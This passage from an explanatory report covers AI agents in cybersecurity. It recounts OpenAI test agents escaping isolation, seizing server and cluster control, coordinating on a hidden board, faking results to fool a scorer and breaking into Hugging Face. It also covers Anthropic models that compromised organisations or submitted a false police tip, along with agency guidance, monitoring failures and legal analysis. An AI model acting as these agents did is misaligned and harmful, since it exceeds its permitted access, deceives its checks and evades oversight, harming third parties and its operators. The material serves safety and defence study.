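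These objections cast more doubt on the percentages than on whether the campaign happened. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an attack that its safeguards failed to prevent, although a company that sells AI for defence benefits when people take AI attacks seriously.

### Judgements that later results overtook

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that Claude's false claims remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Both judgements were reasonable at the time, since no publicly released model had yet finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's three completions in April did not show reliability, but the Astra models' record on Zero Energy did. Those models recovered from any mistakes they made without a person checking their work. AISI's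 November and February estimates of the pace of progress were also out of date by May.

AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it doesn't settle that question for the Astra models either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a related objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict harm directly from test scores, but it gives little reason to doubt the scores themselves, because safeguards may have held, criminals may need time to adopt a new model, and victims may not know what attacked them.

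Researchers have also defined a further threshold, the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". Such an agent could run an operation on the scale of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. It would attack well-defended networks for weeks or longer without supervision, while obtaining its own computers and money and evading attempts to shut it down. Zero Energy tested little of this, because AISI supplied the computers, paid for the tokens and could end a run at any time, and the median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day.

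## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. The isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had provided in the test environment.

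*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

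### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to a shared server at OpenAI, the earliest such action on record | – |
| 12 May | Left the first message there for other agents | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
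| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alert led staff to the test, and they let it run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
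| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | – | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
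| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced its responsibility |

OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access 55 days before it discovered that its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

The discovery also depended on luck, because the alert of 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

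Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner, partly because it used a language model to triage its alerts, but the agents had still moved through its systems for most of a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, because they could not distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. The company instead ran a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. It eventually recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to its later timeline.

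### How far the agents got

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access across several clusters less than 13 hours after reaching the first server. They downloaded four private collections of source code, copied some private data, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets or with the software it distributes.

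At OpenAI, the agents took over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says the agents did not affect customer data or its products.

The incident also affected third parties who had no say in it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents used credentials exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal's own platform remained secure. According to Forlini (2026), OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything by late August. OpenAI's technical report refers to one of the affected services only as "Organization 1".

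### The goal

OpenAI first said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, many of the agents could already work out their flags without using the required flaw. These agents had read the published paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods and reject flags obtained without the flaw. They attacked Hugging Face, the researchers say, mainly to look for clues about how to fool that scorer.

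OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. An agent could have submitted its flag days earlier and passed. In terms of the perceive-act-adapt loop, the agents had a false belief about a part of their environment they could not observe, and they based every later step of the plan on it. This was specification gaming against a rule that OpenAI wasn't applying, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

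The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

Impossible tasks contributed a great deal to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with more computing time were also more likely to find the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and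 on a task with no solution, persistence gave the agents more time to look for something forbidden.

### What the agents treated as permitted

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Their written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works out what to do, shows that they often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

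Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation, although neither had the authority to permit the attack. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent instead of an intruder.

Some agents did observe limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the activity unethical and refused to take part. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. The same group was using stolen credentials at the time, so its limits were hard to predict. No agent tried to alert a person. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only between three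 and six agents that considered it.

### Continuing after obstacles

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared server on 6 July, it wiped the message board and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator control. The agents had a new board two days later. The rebuild had erased their shared memory but did not change their policy. OpenAI had trained the research model in May and June, while agents were using the old board, and parts of that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent gave itself administrator rights to change the date on a post and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. These rewards are a plausible explanation for how quickly the agents had a new board, though nobody has tested this by training the same model without them.

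The board also let the work continue after any single agent stopped. An agent that was running out of computing time could hand its notes to another that had plenty left. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unrelated process ended them. The busiest phase of the attack therefore seems to have ended by accident, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some of those agents mistook the refused connections for maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait.

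### Why the alerts didn't stop it

OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the incident and knows what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

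Better detection alone would not have been enough. The alert on 27 June was correct, and staff traced it to the right test but decided that the test could continue. The agents had been assigned to hack, so signs of hacking probably looked like the test working as intended. In an ordinary security operations centre, an alarming alert often has a legitimate explanation, but here that explanation made a real problem look harmless.

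The people in charge of the response on 5 July also did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although a team had seen it in late May. They saw a compromised server and repaired it. Had they known about the message board, they might have asked why agents that OpenAI had isolated from one another were cooperating.

By 19 July the problem was that the agents moved faster than staff responded. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets by 14:43 and had full control of one of the cluster's machines by 15:59. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. This supports Kott's point that people may respond too slowly to a fast attack. It does not support Kott's warning that intervention is likely to do harm, because stopping the test on any of these dates would have lost OpenAI only some results and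 a little time.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Forlini's *Fortune* article called the incident a "rogue AI attack". McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, considered it "more of a containment story than an attacker story", in which long-established security principles still decided the outcome.

The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they knowingly went beyond the limits their operator had set, but there is little evidence that they had hostile aims of their own. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, and their attempts at deception were aimed mostly at the automated scorer and security checks, and very rarely at people. OpenAI calls the behaviour "misaligned", meaning at odds with what its developers intended.

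"Hyperfocused" doesn't quite fit either, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the experiment. One agent still had a large computing budget when its peers told it to sacrifice its run, and it did. An agent pursuing only its own score would have refused. OpenAI suspects that training in teamwork carried over to a setting where the agents were supposed to work alone.

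The break-in, its dates and OpenAI's late recognition of it are well established, since two companies' records agree on them. The account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that the agents had faked while practising how to deceive the scorer. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious, but they could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed.

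McKerchar is right that stronger isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what the agents would try to do, which matters once a company gives such agents real access to its network.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August. It announced these changes to its tests and training:

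- tighter isolation, with several independent barriers between agents and the internet
- monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- rewards for agents that stop safely or report that a task is broken
- training that teaches agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources
- clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can restart it

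For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If someone had received the 19 July alert at once, this rule would have required a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents were reading the stored secrets. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, the rule would also have reversed that day's decision, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI wants to automate such shutdowns eventually.

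The rewards for stopping address the cause most directly, since so many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. It is uncertain whether the rewards work, because the later GPT-6 Astra still went beyond its assigned scope in the independent tests described in the previous section.

### Anthropic's incidents and the false police tip

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to McKerchar, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had compromised real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. A wider search found a fourth. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to enter a security company's systems.

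Anthropic says that each incident involved a single agent and that none of the agents tried to hide their actions. Its models may have been unsure whether their targets were real, but that explains only part of the behaviour, because Mythos 5 still attacked after Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and then alerts a person. Automatic containment is sensible here because a false positive only interrupts a test.

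In October 2026 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

One case involved no hacking. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) mentions another incident in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead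 of stopping before that step.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police said there was a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable".

The harm was tiny compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, and the tip ended up in spam. But this kind of mistake may be harder to detect. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server and set off alarms, whereas Claude submitted one form through a page open to the public. A monitor that looks for escapes from a test would have missed it, because the test itself had put the agent on the open web. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat during testing, but customers' agents will still encounter forms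 like this one. If a detective had taken the tip seriously, nobody could have corrected the mistake until Anthropic found it.

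## How government agencies and military researchers assess the risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) warns that an AI agent may bypass its instructions to achieve a goal. CISA, which helps protect US civilian networks, released the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It came out on 1 May, eleven weeks before Hugging Face announced its break-in. CSET and the Alan Turing Institute published a broader assessment in 2023, as did the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point in 2026. All three assessments rely mainly on expert judgement, because hardly anyone has kept records of how often such agents cause harm.

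### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote mainly about language-model agents that do any kind of work, including defending networks. They describe five kinds of risk and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An intruder takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
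| Design and configuration | People set the agent up insecurely | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up, so an intruder can use approvals that are out of date |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a malicious request | An agent that installs patches also deletes firewall logs |
| Structure | Errors pass between connected agents and tools | Agents hand an unclear task back and forth until the system slows down, then accept each other's invented results |
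| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result to its cause | Several agents together make an error in a payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one was at fault |

The agencies do not explain how they chose these categories or what evidence they collected. They give no figures for how often each kind of failure occurs, so their scenarios can show how a failure might happen but not how likely it is. An organisation can still use the scenarios as tests, for example by asking its own patching agent to delete a log on a practice machine.

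### From a patch request to deleted logs

In the patching scenario from the first section, the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The insider asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent treats both requests as one job, so it installs the patch and then deletes the logs. The computer allows this because it checks the agent's access rights, not the insider's.

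Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to act for them. The deleted logs might have shown what the insider had been doing on the network. Any remaining record of the deletion may look like routine maintenance by a trusted agent.

The agent's excessive privileges matter more here than its behaviour, although the agencies class this as a behaviour risk. The agent did what it was told, and a model better at following instructions would have done the same. If the agent had been able to write only to the folders that hold programs, it could have misjudged the request in the same way without deleting any logs.

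The agencies recommend several measures that would interrupt this sequence. The organisation could check the requester's authority every time, run agents where they cannot write to logs, or hold every request to delete logs until a person approves it. Denying write access is the most dependable because it works even if nobody recognises the request as malicious, whereas a busy administrator might well approve a request to "clean up" old logs.

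### Uptime at the expense of security

The agencies' example of specification gaming is the agent from the first section that disables security updates to maximise uptime. If updates caused ten minutes of downtime a month, disabling them would improve the agent's results at once and add two hours of uptime a year. The system would become easier to attack, but this would reduce measured uptime only if an intruder took the system down.

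The agencies recommend including security constraints alongside performance goals and testing agents for loopholes. A rule against disabling updates would help, but an agent could obey it and still postpone every update indefinitely. A better rule would set a deadline for each update and let the agent choose the least disruptive hour before then.

### Low-risk tasks and human approval

The agencies advise organisations to use these agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, but they do not define low risk. They acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their detailed advice concerns actions that are clearly not low-risk.

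For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before one acts. This agreement is weak evidence if the agents all run the same model on the same logs, since they are likely to make the same mistake. For high-stakes actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, a person must also approve. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly considers a server unimportant would also be wrong about whether it needs to ask.

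The agencies want people to be able to undo an agent's actions and return the agent to an earlier version. They advise organisations to give an agent limited access at first, expand it in stages and withdraw it after failures. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the problem to a person. Stopping is a safe default for a purchasing agent, because a delayed order seldom does much harm, but an agent defending a network may leave an intruder free to continue if it stops.

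Seven weeks after the guidance appeared, the heads of the same six agencies issued a more urgent message. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, says that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. It calls for fast containment of intruders, which is often not a low-risk task. The two documents don't strictly conflict, because the later one recommends AI tools in general, not letting an agent contain intruders alone. But a security manager who read both could reasonably be unsure how much an agent may do.

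In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian centre's parent agency, clarified the position by advising organisations to begin with well-defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. This suggests that low-risk work is a starting point rather than a permanent limit. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained the original "only". The joint guidance advises organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role, but it sets no threshold.

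The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommended human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed environment. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to shut agents down quickly. That ability is necessary but not enough, because someone must also decide to use it, and OpenAI's staff let their test keep running after the June alert.

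### Six requirements from 2023

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, examined what people would need before they could trust software to defend a network without being assigned each task. The researchers collected evidence between November 2022 and January 2023. One team reviewed recent work from the US, the UK and Australia, and the other used software to search a database of more than 270 million scientific publications for relevant research. They also interviewed 23 experts in government, industry, universities, defence research and international law, and ran small experiments with CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges.

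Lohn and colleagues chose the interviewees for their experience, not at random, so the interviews are useful for identifying concerns but not for estimating how common each one is. They also acknowledge that they had limited time and made targeted rather than comprehensive searches.

They found no autonomous cyber defence system in operation. That finding describes the start of 2023, and products such as Microsoft Defender now isolate computers without asking. The study's six requirements have aged better, because they describe what an owner needs from a defender, however it works:

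- Adaptability: the system continues to work as attackers change their methods.
- Auditability: the system records its decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can review them later even if events moved too fast to follow.
- Directability: operators can redirect the system or shut it down.
- Observability: operators have an accurate, current picture of the network and of how well the system is performing.
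- Security: outsiders cannot steal the system or take control of it.
- Transferability: the system works on real networks that differ from the one it trained on.

A system can be auditable without being observable. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's transcripts afterwards, but nobody was monitoring the transcripts during the tests.

An intruder can more easily steal and study an agent that runs on the machines it protects. Running the agent in a separate data centre makes it easier to guard, but it then depends on a connection that the intruder may be able to disrupt.

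Agents need realistic training for their skills to transfer to real networks, and that takes a lot of computing time. In the researchers' tests of a leading CAGE 2 entry, the simulator took an average of 3.15 milliseconds to work out the result of each action, while the defender took 0.97 milliseconds to choose one. If a more realistic simulator were ten times slower and nothing else changed, training would take almost eight times as long.

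The six requirements have no passing thresholds. Lohn and colleagues recommend that policymakers set initial targets for capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of the decisions a system may make. Until those targets are set, two companies could assess the same defender against the same list and reach opposite conclusions.

### How much speed a defender needs

Lohn and colleagues begin with HermeticWiper, malicious software that Russia used against Ukraine in February 2022. Engineers analysed it within hours and published ways to recognise it, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. The researchers use this case to argue that defenders need to act on an attack in time as well as detect it. The case is less convincing as an argument for removing people from decisions, because the delay for the later victims lasted weeks, which was long enough for a person to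 approve a response.

The study's discussion of autonomy is more balanced than this example suggests. A defender that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, but many situations do not require that speed. Copying large files takes time, and intruders may work slowly to avoid detection. An organisation under attack might also deliberately slow its network so that people can keep up. This is a useful answer to Kott's claim that people are too slow to intervene, because it suggests that a defender can sometimes control the speed of the contest.

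The researchers suggest levels of autonomy like those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm an error could cause. They point out that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. A new agent could sensibly be treated like a junior analyst who needs permission to wipe a server.

### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute argue that AI agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them, and call the gap a "control deficit". They attribute it to four problems that make one another worse.

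The cycle begins with technical limits. Defensive agents trained in simulators do not transfer well to real networks, and people cannot easily tell why an agent chose an action. Language-model agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Operators therefore distrust these systems, and their organisations delay using them. Without experience of agents in use, officials may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Weak governance leaves the dual-use problem unmanaged, because the same advances help attackers and defenders, and attackers adopt them without waiting for approval. As attacks become faster and more numerous, defenders come under pressure to deploy agents before anyone has solved the technical problems.

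Suppose an agent wrongly disconnects a company's main database. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research showing that people forgive a human colleague's mistake much more readily than a machine's. So the company might switch the agent off for a year and learn nothing more about when it can be trusted. If attacks then increased, the company might hurriedly turn it back on with the original fault still there.

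This explanation is plausible, but distrust delays deployment while pressure from attackers speeds it up. The researchers write that organisations will delay, but also that practitioners already use agents in their daily work. Excessive trust, which worried the practitioners in Thurner's study most, can be as dangerous as distrust.

A cycle can also reinforce itself without growing forever. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four problems passes on 80% of any setback to the next. After one full cycle, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the original setback comes back, and over many cycles the total effect levels off at about 1.7 times the original setback. If each problem instead increased the setback by 10%, 146% would come back and the problem would grow with every cycle. Dotterrer and colleagues say that the gap is widening, but they have not measured any of these effects.

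Their method could not have produced such measurements. Over three months of weekly meetings, the team reviewed research, drew on its own experience and that of a group of anonymous experts, and selected the challenges it considered most important. The researchers call the analysis "interpretive and synthetic" and acknowledge that their position in the US military shaped it. Expert judgement of this kind is a reasonable way to choose research priorities, but it doesn't test whether the cycle exists.

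Two of their factual premises also need correction. They describe the 2025 espionage campaign as fully automated, but Anthropic reported that people made several critical decisions during each attack, so that threat appears less autonomous than they thought. They also judged that agents could not yet sustain long attacks reliably. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy have made that judgment out of date, so the present threat is more serious than they thought. Neither correction solves the technical problems of defending agents.

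The researchers propose working on several problems at once. They would make agents' decisions easier to explain, so that operators can build justified trust and governments can learn from experience. They would also improve tests of dangerous abilities and give trusted defenders access to powerful models while withholding it from attackers. The agencies' staged deployment might also weaken the cycle, because even low-risk use gives organisations some experience to base rules on.

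### One agent that can isolate servers

Suppose a company with 200 servers runs a language-model agent that reads alerts and logs and can isolate any server. At 3 a.m., the server that handles customer orders starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The agent classifies the server as controlled by an intruder.

Under the six agencies' guidance, the company should not have given the agent this power, because disconnecting the order server is not a low-risk task. If the company did so anyway, a person would have to approve the disconnection. The agent should receive the necessary access only when it needs it, and should not be able to change its own privileges or delete the record of its actions.

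CSET and the Alan Turing Institute's approach would let the agent's autonomy vary more between actions. The agent might isolate a spare test server automatically, but it would need approval to isolate the order server because an error could stop the company's sales. Under the six requirements, the company would also ask whether the night staff can see the agent's reasons for acting, whether they can reconnect the server if the agent is wrong, and whether the agent will still work after it replaces ten servers.

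Dotterrer and colleagues think defending agents need fundamental technical progress before anyone can trust them on production networks. They also recommend Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which advises against an agent that can see private data, read untrusted content and take consequential actions all at once. The company's agent does all three. It needs the private logs to investigate and can't avoid text written by attackers, so the practical solution is to stop it from acting alone. It could recommend isolation and leave the decision to a person or to simple code with fixed limits.

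| | Six agencies | CSET and the Alan Turing Institute | Army Cyber Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | Agencies' judgement and invented scenarios | Literature reviews and 23 interviews | Literature review and expert discussion |
| Agents considered | Mainly language-model agents, for any task | Mainly defenders trained by reinforcement learning | Attacking and defending agents |
| May the agent isolate the order server alone? | No | Perhaps later, if its tests justify it | Not yet |
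| Main disadvantage of caution | Less efficiency | Slower response | Attackers gain an advantage |
| Probability of harm | None given | None given | None given |

All three would restrict the agent's powers, record its decisions and make sure that people could intervene. They also consider existing tests inadequate. Their agreement is useful, but it is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be, because the assessments draw partly on the same field of research. CSET and the Alan Turing Institute also interviewed government experts from three of the five countries whose agencies later wrote the 2026 guidance.

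These sources differ most on how much autonomy would eventually be acceptable. Lohn and colleagues describe a future defender that makes high-stakes decisions without prior approval, while people set its limits, coach it and audit it. Most of the people they consulted considered partial autonomy a necessary step toward that. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and do not say in their guidance when that could stop. Dotterrer and colleagues worry more about the danger of waiting, but do not conclude that defending agents are ready.

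These differences partly reflect their audiences. The agencies advise organisations that have little expertise and may deploy an agent now. Lohn and colleagues advised governments on research that might take years. The Army researchers were thinking about adversaries who could use the same technology first.

### The missing probability

The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, to find failures caused by interactions between parts of a system. Analysts using it ask how each control action could be unsafe. The company's agent could isolate a healthy server, fail to isolate a compromised one, act too late or reconnect a server too soon. The method is good for finding dangers that nobody had considered, but analysts can't use it to estimate how often each would happen.

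To choose between letting the agent act alone and requiring approval, the company would need to estimate its yearly loss under each arrangement:

yearly loss = (H × f × C) + (A × m × D)

H is the number of harmless incidents the agent examines, f is the share in which it wrongly isolates a server, and C is the cost of each resulting outage. A is the number of real attacks, m is the share that the arrangement fails to stop, and D is the damage from each unstopped attack.

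Suppose the company has 2,000 harmless incidents and 2 attacks a year, an outage costs $10,000, and an attack nobody stops costs $1 million. These figures and the error rates below are invented.

| Arrangement | Wrong isolations (f) | Attacks not stopped (m) | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each isolation | 0.1% | 35% | $720,000 |
| The agent acts alone | 1% | 20% | $600,000 |
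| The agent acts alone, with more errors | 2% | 20% | $800,000 |

Requiring approval would cost less only if the agent wrongly isolated servers in more than 1.6% of harmless incidents, so a rate of 2% rather than 1% would change the decision. The company cannot determine from any of the three assessments whether its agent's rate is above or below 1.6%.

The company could partly answer this by having the agent record what it would do, without letting it act. If the agent chose no wrong isolations in 190 typical harmless incidents, the company could be about 95% confident that its true rate of wrong isolations was below 1.6%, provided the incidents were independent. At 2,000 incidents a year, the test would take about five weeks.

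Measuring the share of attacks the agent fails to stop would take far longer. Even if the company could tell whether each of the agent's choices would have stopped the attack, it would need 14 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 20% of the time, which would take seven years at two attacks a year. The company would therefore have to stage attacks on a copy of its network, which may be easier to defend than the original. An intruder who learned how the agent makes decisions could also deliberately trigger wrong isolations, and the rate measured during those five quiet weeks would no longer apply.

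## Automatic counter-attack and the law

In August 2014 Wired magazine published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would watch incoming traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack, and could then counter-attack without human involvement. Most of the defenders in earlier sections acted only on their owners' machines, but MonsterMind would have acted on computers in other countries.

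Wired described the programme as "in the works", and the NSA declined to comment on the details. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* attributes the disclosure to a leaked document, and the Monitor to the interviews. Neither report establishes whether the software ever ran or what its counter-attacks would have done. Six years later, Deeks (2020) wrote only that the NSA "reportedly developed, or at least sought to develop" such a system, in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*

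The US military has acknowledged a more limited tool, Tutelage, which inspects three million packets of data per second on a Defense Department system to block attacks, according to a 2016 Pentagon advisory report cited by Deeks. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, considers automatic blocking lawful because it has no effects in another country. Legal problems arise when the response extends beyond the defender's own network.

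### Innocent machines

Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. Snowden gave the example of an attacker in China who makes an attack seem to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

Suppose that MonsterMind never mistook harmless traffic for an attack, and that 60% of attacks came through hijacked machines. If it always struck the machine that sent the traffic, 60% of its counter-attacks would hit an innocent party. A better detector wouldn't reduce that share, because the detector already made no errors. Disabling the hijacked machine might stop the attack, so the programme could look successful to anyone who counted only the attacks it stopped.

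People also find these decisions hard. Deeks describes how US agencies argued for weeks about whether to tell other countries beforehand of a plan to sabotage computer services that Islamic State was using there. MonsterMind would have had to resolve that kind of question in seconds or act without resolving it.

### Five legal tests

Haataja imagines a defensive agent called Chaos, which state A uses to protect its government networks. When blocking fails to stop an attack from state B, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computers there. Whether this is lawful depends on several judgements, and engineers can make only part of each one in advance.

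| Test | What someone must judge | Before deployment | At the moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who attacked, and whether a state is legally responsible | Which technical signs point to which known groups | Whether those signs are genuine this time |
| Necessity | Whether something milder would stop the attack | How well blocking works against expected attacks | Whether blocking is failing now, and whether talks could work |
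| Proportionality | Whether the response goes too far | Limits on its strength and duration | The damage so far, and the likely side effects |
| Distinction (in armed conflict) | Whether the target is military or civilian | Which kinds of target are permitted | What this machine does today, and who else relies on it |
| Sovereignty | Whether the response violates another state's authority over its territory | Which effects abroad the government will risk | Where the machine is, and what the response does there |

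A state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", which most governments judge by its scale and effects. New Zealand gives the example of a cyber operation that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor and causes serious damage and deaths. Chaos would therefore need information about what had happened outside the network, which logs might not contain. Haataja argues that engineers could program some thresholds in advance, but that calling something an armed attack is partly a political decision, which they cannot reduce to code.

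A state may respond to less serious attacks with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that it may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the prevailing view, states can't take countermeasures against a criminal gang acting on its own behalf. The victim's rights might therefore differ between two attacks that look identical in the logs, depending on whether the attacker works for a state.

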